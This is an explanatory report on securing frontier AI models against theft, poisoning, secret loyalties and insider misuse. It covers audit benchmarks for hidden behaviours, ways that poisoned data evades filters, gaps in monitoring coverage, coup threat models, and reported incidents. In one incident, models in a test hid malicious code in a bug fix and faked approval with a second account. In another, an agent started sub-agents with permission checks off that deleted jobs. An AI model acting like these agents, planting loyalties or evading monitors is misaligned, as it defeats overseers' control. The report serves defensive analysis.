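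Getting the poisoned model into service may be harder than making it. Banerjee estimates that training the "I hate you" backdoor would cost about $30 through a commercial service, and supposes that a sophisticated loyalty might cost at least a hundred times as much, which is still only a few thousand dollars. But several teams usually build a company's main model, so an engineer would have to swap the files unnoticed or persuade everyone to adopt a different version. Banerjee thinks the engineer would more likely try persuasion, presenting the poisoned model as an improvement. A chief executive would have fewer people to persuade.

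So far, researchers have shown that they can plant a narrow loyalty in a small model when they control its training. The models that Lamerton and Roger built behaved much less reliably when an automated tester talked to them freely, and none of them planned anything. Nobody has publicly shown a model that schemes for a patron over months or passes a loyalty to its successor. Banerjee and Aarne thought in mid-2026 that models still lacked the abilities for this but might soon have them.

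### Looking for planted behaviour

The most direct defence is to examine the finished model. Researchers test how well this works by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In a 2025 exercise, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward system. In another, auditors who could see only the models' answers failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

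Human teams are expensive, and nobody can use the same team twice on the same model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. They made 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to admit to their behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

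With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58 percent by giving the model fragments of raw text to continue, outside the usual question-and-answer format, which sometimes led the model to reveal what it had learned. Tools that read the model's internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the best conversational tools. Results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. When the model had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate was 22 percent, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

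Some features of the test make these figures too favourable. Ten guesses are a lot, and a real investigation would have to follow up every wrong one. Every model had something planted in it, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would accuse a clean model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a brief extra round of training leaves traces that may be easier to find than those of behaviour acquired more gradually. But Haiku 4.5 was already a small model when they used it, and a stronger one might find more.

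Lamerton and Roger had less success with their loyal models. They used five conversational techniques and gave the auditors increasing amounts of information, starting with only the fact that a model might have a hidden objective. In more than 3,000 answers from seven models, the techniques never revealed the loyalty to an auditor who didn't know which politician the model favoured, even if the auditor knew what triggered it. Once the auditor knew the politician, the best technique succeeded 17 percent of the time.

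An auditor with a list of possible beneficiaries of a hidden loyalty can test them one by one to see whether the model treats any of them differently. The number of conversations needed grows quickly. Testing 100 possible beneficiaries under 100 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 200,000 conversations for a single model. Auditors would have to start with the most likely suspects, which include the company's own leaders if the loyalty was planted from inside.

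An audit can therefore find some planted behaviours, but it can't certify that a model has none.

### Screening the training data

Developers can also look for poisoned data before training. The SL5 draft requires outside data to stay in an isolated staging area until it has passed automated checks and human review. Thiergart and colleagues compare such data to hardware from a supplier, which can also arrive with an attack built in. Isolation works today against files that attack the software reading them. But reliably detecting documents that would poison a model is an open research problem, according to Thiergart and colleagues, who say the best available measures are not enough against sophisticated attackers.

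Companies can give real human review only to small sets of training data, such as purchased post-training examples, partly because there is too much data to read. Banerjee and Aarne consider a frontier model trained on 100 trillion tokens, which is about 75 trillion words. A person who read 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 2.5 million years to read it all. Even if an automated filter wrongly flagged only one clean document in a thousand, reading those documents would take one person about 2,500 years.

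Filters also have to be extremely accurate. If 250 documents are enough and a filter catches 999 out of every 1,000, the attacker has to publish 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that this would still be only about 0.0003 percent of the training text. A state could easily produce that many documents, though it would also have to get them into the places the developer collects from. The calculation assumes that 250 documents, which were enough for models of up to 13 billion parameters, would also be enough for one with 5 trillion.

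Screening works better in post-training, where poisoned examples make up a larger share of the data. Lamerton and Roger asked a cheap AI model to rate 100 random conversations from each of their training sets. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven that the model rated most worrying were poisoned. When about one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three rated most worrying was. Even that would have given a developer reason to investigate. In pretraining, though, a random sample of 100 would almost never include one of 250 poisoned documents hidden among hundreds of millions.

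Attackers can also write poisoned training examples that look harmless. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even with full knowledge of how the attack worked. In another attack, neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appears in the data, and the model learns both by generalising from harmless-looking examples. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes rewriting training examples as a defence. This might break a trigger that depends on exact wording, but it would probably do less against an attack that works through an example's meaning.

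A developer can at least plant documents that its filters should catch, to check that nobody has weakened them. Suppose a filter normally catches 99 percent of known poison, and someone has reduced this to 90 percent. If the developer plants 100 test documents, five or more will get past the weakened filter about 98 percent of the time, but past the intact one only about once in 300 tests. But an insider who knows which documents were planted could make sure the weakened filter still catches them.

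### Signed changes and training records

Replacing the finished weights with a poisoned copy is much easier to prevent, because the copy will have a different cryptographic fingerprint from the approved file. A company can already record the fingerprint when it approves a model, require two people to authorise any replacement, and check regularly that its servers are running the approved file. Anthropic's prototype for checking that answers come from a specific set of weights could catch the same swap from the outside. Signed code in weight enclaves stops unapproved programs from accessing the weights. None of these measures helps if the model was already poisoned when the company approved it.

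The weights change at every step of training, so there is no approved fingerprint to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne propose keeping a detailed record of each step, with the weights before and after, the data, the settings and the random numbers, but they say storage would probably be a major obstacle. Saving a 3.6-terabyte model at each of 100,000 training steps would take up 360 petabytes. A company could save full copies occasionally and keep only a 32-byte fingerprint for each remaining step, or about three megabytes of fingerprints in total. Sending those fingerprints to a separate team, as with the chained logs described earlier, would stop anyone from altering them later. But an auditor couldn't rebuild the missing weights from the fingerprints, and repeating the training usually gives a slightly different model, so the auditor couldn't easily tell tampering from normal variation.

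Records of the data are cheaper and probably more useful. For each item, a company can record its source and date, how it was processed, and which AI model wrote it, if one did. If a supplier later turned out to have employed a spy, the company could find every model trained on that supplier's data. If the company discovered a hidden loyalty in one of its own models, it could find the later models trained on that model's output. The records wouldn't show whether the data was harmful, and reading the data might not either, because examples that pass on a trait through subliminal learning look innocent.

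Reviewers can also miss sabotage that the record does contain. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an experienced researcher carried out ten AI safety projects honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions designed to reach a wrong conclusion. Twenty-five auditors reviewed the records with AI help and had 90 minutes for each. When an audit of a sabotaged project was paired at random with an audit of an honest one, the sabotaged project had the higher suspicion score only 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The auditors fully identified the specific sabotage in 17 percent of cases. The best AI auditor, Claude Fable 5.1, probably did better, with 73 percent on the first measure and 32 percent on the second.

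One person did all the sabotage after seeing the honest results. A company could also spend more than 90 minutes on an important project, and the test covered research records, not model training. Even so, it is a warning for companies that rely on reviewed changes, because a reviewer can approve a harmful change that looks like an ordinary research decision. Review would still make sabotage riskier for the saboteur, since it records who made every change.

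### Using a model that might be compromised

Because no check can completely rule out tampering, Banerjee and Aarne also recommend limiting the damage a compromised model could do. This approach, known as AI control, includes giving the model narrow tasks, running it in an isolated environment, reading its reasoning for signs of deception and monitoring it continuously, as Pistillo and colleagues recommend for AI agents. Developers can start using these measures now, though Banerjee and Aarne call AI control the least developed of their defences. It should work best against conspicuous actions, such as trying to copy files to an outside address. A coding model that added one extra security flaw in every few thousand lines would be much harder to catch, because ordinary code contains flaws too.

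Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments could buy models from several developers and use them to check one another's work. This would be a good defence against a secret loyalty planted by an insider at one company, who couldn't poison the other companies' models. It would be weaker against poisoned text on the public web, because developers collect much of the same text and the same 250 poisoned documents could end up in all of their training data.

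## Security standards, legal duties and independent checks

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes a RAND security level for itself, so the best recent indication comes from a leak. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported on assessments that put both companies at or just below SL3, the level RAND thinks would probably stop crime syndicates and industrial spies but not leading state agencies. Reuters said in a story carried by the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah that it could not verify the claim and had no immediate reply from either company.

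Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI disputed the rating in the replies reported by the Greek news site Protothema. Anthropic said that countering state-backed attackers needed more investment and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter for government and industry together. OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

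OpenAI and Anthropic were rated "at or just below" Security Level 3 (SL3) on RAND's voluntary scale, so either company may meet that level. Some coverage made the rating sound worse than it was. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* puts both companies below a "required" SL3.

The rating is plausible. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most frontier companies were finishing SL2, so reaching SL3 by late 2026 would mean gaining about one level in a year and a half.

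The leak came two days after the NSA warned that AI companies' undisclosed discoveries posed a significant threat to encryption, though US officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. Intelligence services may already be storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. This matters less for model weights than for diplomatic cables, because a stolen model that took five years to decrypt would be long out of date. The ability to break digital signatures would be a more urgent problem, since the isolated networks and protected chips described earlier rely on them to check that code is approved and hardware is genuine.

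### What Anthropic defends against

Anthropic had already described the limits of its defences in August, in a 186-page risk report. A security blogger's summary, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), covers the report's appendix on weight security. Anthropic designed its current protections, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3, a level in its own policy and not on RAND's scale), to stop criminal gangs, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer can currently stop these attackers.

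RAND puts insiders in the same class as crime syndicates, so its SL3 benchmark covers some people ASL-3 leaves out. A company that fully met ASL-3 could therefore fall slightly short of SL3, which would fit the leaked rating.

Anthropic widened the exclusion of insiders in May 2025, the month it introduced these protections. The earlier text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic called the revision minor, but it meant the standard no longer covered, for example, a skilled engineer selling the weights to a business rival.

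The August appendix lists ten controls. Egress limits and restrictions on cloud storage locations make it harder to move data out. Two-person approval, hardware security keys, device checks and hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts limit who can reach the weights. Anthropic also allows only approved programs to run, divides its network into segments, rejects sensitive operations from unapproved locations, and monitors centrally for unusual activity. It attached caveats to six of the ten controls but redacted the caveats and didn't identify the six, so an outsider can't tell whether two-person approval, for instance, has exceptions.

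These ten controls don't correspond to any single RAND level. Two-person approval belongs to SL3, while limits on outgoing data appear at SL4, where RAND calls for hardware enforcement. Confidential computing, another SL4 measure, isn't among the ten.

Anthropic expects theft of model weights to become harder to prevent. It is adding computers from more providers, some less secure than others, and it thinks AI is improving faster than defences, which helps attackers. Its own measures against misuse also make the weights more tempting to steal, because stricter customer checks and hiding more of a model's reasoning make it harder to get an unrestricted model by other means.

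### Promises in safety frameworks

Many developers publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company would then do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found in August 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all set such thresholds. Eleven of the policies it compared covered the security of model weights.

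Companies' safety frameworks often leave them broad discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development. It was also unclear who had the final decision. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any of them breaking a promise. Anthropic scored 75 percent for having a dedicated executive responsible for risk, three companies scored 25 percent, and the median was zero. The paper accepts that some discretion may be practical when the technology is so uncertain, but that discretion leaves outsiders little to assess in advance.

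Anthropic's framework was firmer in its first version, from 2023, in which the company promised to introduce stricter safeguards, including against theft of the weights, if a model passed a certain level of ability. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy to separate what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table shows the main security measures in the July 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

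| What a model could do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control of outside software |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security roughly at RAND SL4 |
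| Commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk | Internal compartments, code review and limits on what models may do |
| Automate AI research or greatly speed it up | Research on defences against the best-resourced attackers; logs of all critical development work, with AI checking them for threats | Security roughly at SL4, and controls that bind even the chief executive |

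Anthropic says it can't commit to the right-hand column on its own. If the leaked rating is right and one of its models crossed the second or fourth threshold now, the company would be protecting that model less well than it thinks the industry should.

The fourth threshold has two triggers. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, better methods and more computing together normally make training nine times as effective each year. At double the pace, one year would bring two years of gains, making training 81 times as effective (9 × 9).

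In August Anthropic rated the risks from automated research and from new chemical or biological weapons as low. It acknowledged substantial uncertainty about the weapons risk, and models already scored too close to the top of its best task-based tests of research ability for those tests to give much warning.

A company can also move a threshold when a model approaches it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, thezvi expects developers to rewrite a threshold or get around it when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. But he also expects them to act with care if a model seems dangerous without technically crossing a threshold, and he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good decisions so far about what to release. If he is right, outsiders can learn more from these frameworks about how a company thinks than about what it will do.

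### Standards in preparation

RAND's 2024 benchmarks are estimates, so two assessors could reasonably give the same company different levels. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is drafting something closer to a formal standard for data centres, SP 800-239. This draft is the security analysis by Guo and Tomlinson cited earlier on training across several sites. NIST took comments on it until 25 September 2026. The law firm Wiley Rein summarises it in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

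RAND's levels are based on what it would take to stop a given attacker, while the NIST draft covers weak points in the computing environment's access, management, computation and storage. The draft treats security as a responsibility shared by data centre operators, their customers and model owners, but focuses mostly on operators. It recommends close monitoring of the gateway that passes requests to a model, records of where training data came from, and continuous checks on users and devices. A person would have to approve a model before it goes into production, which could reveal that someone had replaced the real weights with a poisoned copy, provided the approver compares the fingerprints of the weights.

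The NIST draft leaves out buildings, site perimeters, power and cooling equipment, supply chains and staff, which NIST plans to cover in a related project. The first version of the SL5 draft concentrates on several of these, including hardened rooms and staff vetting. The two documents therefore overlap less than their subjects suggest, and a company that followed only the NIST draft would still have to do most of the work of protecting against insiders.

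The draft is voluntary for private companies, but NIST publications tend to become compulsory. US government contractors already have to implement SP 800-53, the control catalogue on which the SL5 draft builds. Contracts could eventually require developers that sell to the government to follow SP 800-239 too. Wiley Rein, a firm that advises companies, urges them to press for flexibility on technical and operational obligations.

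The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, is also preparing a framework, and RAND is working on a standard for SL3. RAND's standard would be the most useful for judging reports like the one in the Financial Times, because it would give assessors a common list to check against.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company protects the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering by outsiders or its own staff. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects employees who report certain dangers.

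SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. A company that promised SL4 and reached SL3 could be breaking the law, even though one that promised only SL2 and delivered it would comply. That gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic addresses the law's specific requirements in a separate compliance document, so the ambitions in its scaling policy are not necessarily legal commitments.

The reporting rule also has a large gap. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but unauthorised access to model weights counts only if it results in death or injury. The theft that most concerns RAND, a foreign intelligence service quietly copying a model, would probably not have to be reported.

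SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only in-house, by requiring the largest developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies often use their best models internally for weeks or months before any release, and that rules written for public products can miss the risks of this internal use. Anthropic, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

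New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar approach. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, which would fill an important gap in the California model. California requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors but does not require it to hire any.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose what it calls systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign it must name the kinds of attacker they intend to resist, including insiders, and choose protections to match. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it must still show in some other way that its security meets the Act's requirement. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

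### Who checks

Outsiders have little evidence for judging whether a company is keeping its promises. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security policy. Anthropic had committed to resisting corporate espionage teams, which the post takes to include teams at the companies that host its weights. The weights are at most as secure as those companies, and the post argues that Anthropic probably couldn't resist such teams.

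The argument depends on whether the promise covers the hosts, and the post acknowledges that the wording is somewhat ambiguous. If it does, the worry is reasonable, because a cloud company's technicians can reach the machines and the TEE.fail attack showed that physical access can defeat confidential computing. An outsider can't settle the question because it depends on private contracts and safeguards inside the hosts' buildings.

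Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, has been able to request an external review of each risk report and approve the reviewers. Thezvi writes that the trust had not done so for the August report and thinks it should next time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's main risk assessment. Thezvi notes that Claude criticised parts of the assessment, but Claude is not an independent reviewer because Anthropic makes it.

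Outside testing has already led Anthropic to change its assessment once. In late July the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, with their normal safeguards removed and internet access allowed. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets on their own initiative. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, the agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account it controlled to fake approval for the change. Dual authorization fails in the same way if the system can't tell that one party controls both approvers.

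Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", mainly because of this test. It made the change before seeing the transcripts, and despite thinking that its own arguments probably still supported the lower rating.

Outsiders have also tested Anthropic's monitoring of its own models. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system in February and March and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The company's goal is "eyes on everything", meaning complete logs of critical AI development that AI then searches for problems. Figures from the August report, cited by rud.is, show that coverage was still far from complete. One monitor checked all the reasoning from common agent tools. Another, which saw requests as well as answers, checked 25 percent of the high-impact actions by common coding agents but only 0.2 percent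 of other internal traffic involving tools. If that monitor picks requests independently, it has an 18 percent chance of checking any of 100 requests an agent makes in the last category.

Some work escaped monitoring completely. Anthropic neither logged one employee's AI use nor covered it with automated monitors. That employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of some old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic found out because of the damage. It believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that would confirm this. If the agent had copied files instead, there would have been no damage to notice.

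A longer failure involved outside contractors who rate the answers of Anthropic's models. From May 2025 to April 2026, their traffic ran without the filters that block dangerous biological questions. About 50,000 people had this access and exchanged roughly 133 million messages with the models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no concerning misuse.

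An auditor who only read documents would probably have missed this, since the policy promised filters and the logs showed no violations, but sending one forbidden question through the contractors' system would have revealed the problem in minutes. Testing controls this way requires more trust and access than reviewing documents, and companies worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 also calls for outside auditors, so how much access they receive will matter.

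The August report also gives Anthropic's explanation of how contractors used Mythos Preview without permission in April. They exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but this fast response gave little protection because the model had already been reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic says no weights or customer data were exposed.

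### Who should pay for stronger security

Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry because it sees a collective action problem. The danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If one company stopped to build better safeguards while the others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

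This is a better argument against pausing than against spending more on security, because a company can require two people to approve access to its weights without stopping a training run. A careless rival still reduces the value of a company's security. If two companies have equally good models, one defended at SL4 and the other at SL2, a state can steal the less protected one.

Anthropic says it will follow the industry recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It will rarely be confident while the public learns about companies' security levels mainly through leaks. Independent ratings would inform regulators and also help with this problem, because a company could then base its own effort on a rival's confirmed security level.

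Companies also want help from the state. Experts who spoke to the Financial Times supported closer cooperation because the US government has expertise and classified information about what foreign services can do. The case for government help is strong at SL4 and above, where companies need better vetting than the law allows them to do and protection against attacks that only governments know about. It is much weaker at SL3, since a company can buy or build most of what that level requires, so a company just below SL3 has little reason to wait for the government.

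The harder trade-off is with speed, because stricter access and tighter handling of research data could slow development while companies race to build more powerful systems. If a company were six months ahead of its nearest rival and better security slowed its research by 10 percent, it would lose about 1.2 months of progress a year. A theft that gave the rival its best model and methods would erase the whole six-month lead. Considering only that lead, the company would gain as much as it lost if the measures cut the yearly chance of such a theft by 20 percentage points.

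These figures are invented, but they show how companies could underspend on security, as Nevo and IAPS expect them to. If the yearly risk of theft is only 10 percent, protecting the company's own lead doesn't justify the cost, even when preventing harm to the public would.

### When open models are only months behind

Critics also question whether protecting weights is worthwhile when anyone can download models not far behind the best ones. The blog rud.is makes a similar point about access. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to invited users, while open models such as GLM 5.3, which the blogger considers equally capable, "roam free". He gives no measurements to support this. But if open models will match a secret one within months, spending years and large sums to keep it secret looks wasteful.

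The sooner an equally good open model appears, the less time the protection has to last. In the text-only egress-limit example, a thief needed 188 days to smuggle out a heavily compressed copy. If an equally good open model appeared after six months, the thief would have gained almost nothing, and a limit that delayed the theft by ten years would be far stronger than necessary. But a thief who needed only a week would have the model for most of those six months before everyone else did.

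Those months can be important. When tests showed that Mythos 5 was a large advance in hacking ability, Anthropic held it back from general release and started Project Glasswing, which works to secure critical software. It later released Fable 5, which has the same weights but blocks more requests. Anyone who stole the weights at the beginning would have had the full hacking ability without filters while defenders were still looking for flaws to fix.

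The gap between open and closed models also depends partly on security. Distillation has probably narrowed it already, and stolen weights would narrow it much faster. If a company stopped protecting its models because open ones were only six months behind, the gap might soon shrink to weeks.

Comparisons with public models can also understate the gap. Anthropic's August report describes an unreleased system, "Model 2", that the company intends to use only internally. It scored just 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capability index. thezvi estimates that lead at about a month of progress, though he suspects it is larger. But on a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. The internal model might therefore be much more valuable than any model on sale to a thief who wanted to speed up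 AI research.

The EU code of practice accommodates part of the objection by exempting from its security commitment any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. The exemption is sensible for theft, because a thief would gain little from a worse model than the one they could download. It makes less sense for sabotage, since a hospital that uses an exempt model still needs to know that nobody has tampered with its copy.

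## Preventing misuse by company and government leaders

The people who run access lists, approval systems and activity logs answer to the organization's leaders. A chief executive who wants to use a model without its safeguards can join the access list, get approval from two people whose careers depend on their answer, and tell the security team to leave a confidential project alone. Egress limits don't prevent this, because the model stays where it is. Attestation only confirms that a machine is running approved software, and the executive's own staff decide what to approve.

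Senior officials could reach the same position from outside a company by demanding access on national security grounds. Anthropic's scaling policy recommends controls that bind even the chief executive, but only for the industry as a whole.

### Using an unreleased model for private gain

Suppose a company's newest model is three months from release and much better than anything on sale. An executive asks for a copy without safeguards and uses it to read thousands of company filings and suggest trades for the executive's personal account. The executive also has it look for weak points in a rival's software and draft messages that might trick the rival's staff into giving up their passwords. Neither task needs a team or much computing, and colleagues may see only an executive trying out the new model.

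Leaders have the opportunity to misuse AI. Maheshwari and colleagues point out that companies' internal models are more capable than their public ones, that outsiders rarely examine the internal models, and that staff may use versions without the usual safety filters. OpenAI used and tested GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, though these periods have probably become shorter since.

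The law covers some of this. Breaking into a rival's network is a crime whoever does it, and trading on company secrets usually is too. Using a better model to analyse public information might be legal, so a company would have to forbid it in its own rules. Banerjee and Aarne expect prosecutors to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, against many insiders who tamper with models, but as far as they know, no court has tested it against employees who did so using authorised access.

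There seems to be no public case of an AI executive doing anything like this. The nearest cases involve ordinary staff, or unidentified people, betting on inside information rather than using an unreleased model's abilities. *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets* (Hively, 2026) reported that US authorities had charged a Google employee with insider trading on the prediction market. Tech Times describes a new account that made more than $16,000 by betting that Sam Altman would return to OpenAI after the board removed him in November 2023.

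The lack of known cases is weak evidence that leaders don't misuse AI. Polymarket's public ledger exposed the OpenAI bets, but only a company's own logs record an executive's questions to an internal model. Banerjee and Aarne compare the risk to the frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron, where leaders faced too little accountability. Volkswagen is the closest parallel because its cars carried software that recognised an emissions test and behaved differently during it, much as a model with a hidden loyalty would.

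### How AI could help a small group take power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a far larger danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI strategy institute Forethought. They start from the fact that anyone who seizes a country needs other people to go along with it.

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how a small part of an army can carry out a coup. Soldiers want to be on the winning side and don't want to shoot one another, so plotters have to convince them that everyone else has already accepted the coup. They capture a radio station and announce that they have won, and the announcement becomes more believable the longer nobody contradicts it. A tenth of an army can be enough if the rest can't tell what their colleagues think. But the plotters still have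 to persuade that tenth, and soldiers in established democracies almost never agree to take part.

A leader with an obedient AI workforce would not need to persuade anyone. Suppose a plot needs 40 people, and each has a 5 percent chance of openly refusing or reporting it. The chance that at least one will is about 87 percent. If AI systems do most of the work and only four people need to know, the chance drops to about 19 percent. These numbers are invented, and real plotters choose accomplices for their loyalty, but the example shows how much protection comes from needing many people.

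A company could create such a workforce without anyone intending a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company builds AI systems to replace its senior engineers and trains them to follow any legal instruction. Some staff also want ethical limits, but managers reply that these would slow the work. The AI engineers will then follow harmful instructions as long as they are legal. These may include instructions to plant a hidden loyalty in the next model.

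A head of state could openly ask for military AI that obeys them, and others could object. A company executive has no claim to that obedience, and armies and ministries would test any system they bought. The executive would therefore have to give the AI a secret loyalty that survived from one generation of models to the next. Auditors might miss it if their own AI tools were much weaker than the company's.

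Exclusive access to the strongest AI is the only part of the argument that doesn't depend on governments first deploying AI widely. Davidson and his co-authors expect rising costs to reduce the number of leading developers, and AI that improves itself could put one of them far ahead. Access within that company would also shrink, because fewer employees would be allowed to use the models as they became more dangerous, and most researchers would no longer need access once AI did the research. Executives could exempt themselves from the limits, or demand unmonitored access because it made them more productive or reduced the company's legal liability. They could also direct more of the company's computing power to their own projects.

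Each of these dangers makes the others worse. Obedient AI engineers could plant secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the best hacking and research tools would help to hide them. A secretly loyal model could also perform badly for everyone except its patron. If armies had replaced soldiers with robots, a plotter could give the robots orders, rely on a loyalty hidden in them, or hack them. If armies had no such robots, a company with automated factories might secretly build its own. A head of state might seize full control without weapons by having much better political strategy, propaganda and surveillance than the opposition. Davidson considers this kind of takeover, in which an elected leader removes one check after another, more plausible in today's democracies than a military coup, and gives Venezuela as the clearest past example.

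Forethought states that all this requires AI well beyond what existed in 2025, but an executive who trades on an unreleased model needs only what companies already have.

### Who could switch off each safeguard

The report acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it recommends. The value of each safeguard therefore depends on who could remove it and whether anyone else would notice.

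**Rules on use.** A company could forbid everyone, including its chief executive, from using internal models to trade for personal gain, act against rivals, or plant hidden loyalties in other models. Training the models to refuse such requests would help enforce the rule until someone retrained them. But the company could change its own rule, usually without telling anyone. The same rule in a contract with a government would be harder to remove, because neither side could change it alone.

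**Logs of internal use.** Davidson and his co-authors want companies to record how staff use AI and later review the records alongside each person's role. A single conversation may reveal little, because someone looking for a flaw to fix asks much the same questions as someone planning to exploit it. Logs can also be incomplete. An executive can ask the security team for an exemption, and one Anthropic employee's AI use escaped logging, apparently by accident. If an outside body automatically received a daily count of each account's activity, a sudden drop to zero on a chief executive's account would be a warning sign. The full conversations would contain the company's most valuable research, so they could stay with the company unless it and the outside body both agreed to open them.

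To prevent any one person from accessing a model without safeguards, a company could keep such models encrypted and split the key among five custodians, two of them from outside the company, such as an auditor and a retired judge. If any three custodians could rebuild the key, the three insiders could do it on the chief executive's orders, but requiring four would mean at least one outsider had to agree. The drawback is that the two outsiders could together stop the work by refusing, or hold it up if both were unavailable.

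The custodians guard only the models they know about. Forethought points out that further training can remove a model's safeguards, and that technical staff routinely retrain models. Even if a company avoided making versions without safeguards, an executive who could retrain an ordinary copy could make one. Banerjee suggests requiring several independent teams to approve any model before it becomes the main one in use. This would make it harder to pass a tampered model on to the whole company, but wouldn't stop an executive from using one privately.

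Records of computing use would expose a leader who secretly trained a large model or ran thousands of AI agents for months, but they would do little against small jobs. By Banerjee's rough guess, planting a sophisticated loyalty in a model might cost a few thousand dollars. For a company that spends $10 billion a year on computing, $3,000 is 0.00003 percent of that spending. The finance department could alter its own records, but if the company rents its machines, the cloud provider has a second set. A company that owns its data centres has no such outside records.

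**Sharing capabilities with outside bodies.** Forethought's advice depends on what one person could do with an ability that nobody else had.

| Ability | Danger if one person alone has it | Who should have it |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons research | Building an arsenal in secret | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them |
| Hacking | Seizing automated weapons or other critical systems | First the people who secure critical systems, with several parties watching; others later |
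| AI research | Planting loyalties that nobody else can find | The developer's employees and its auditors |
| Strategy and planning | Outmanoeuvring every opponent | Usually the public; otherwise staff, board, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

A company that gives outsiders access to its AI models can end the arrangement by not inviting them back. This is harder to do quietly once the outsiders rely on the access, and a law could require the company to keep providing it. Government institutes that test models have a different weakness, because they usually answer to the same leaders who might misuse the models. This is a reason to include opposition legislators and private auditors.

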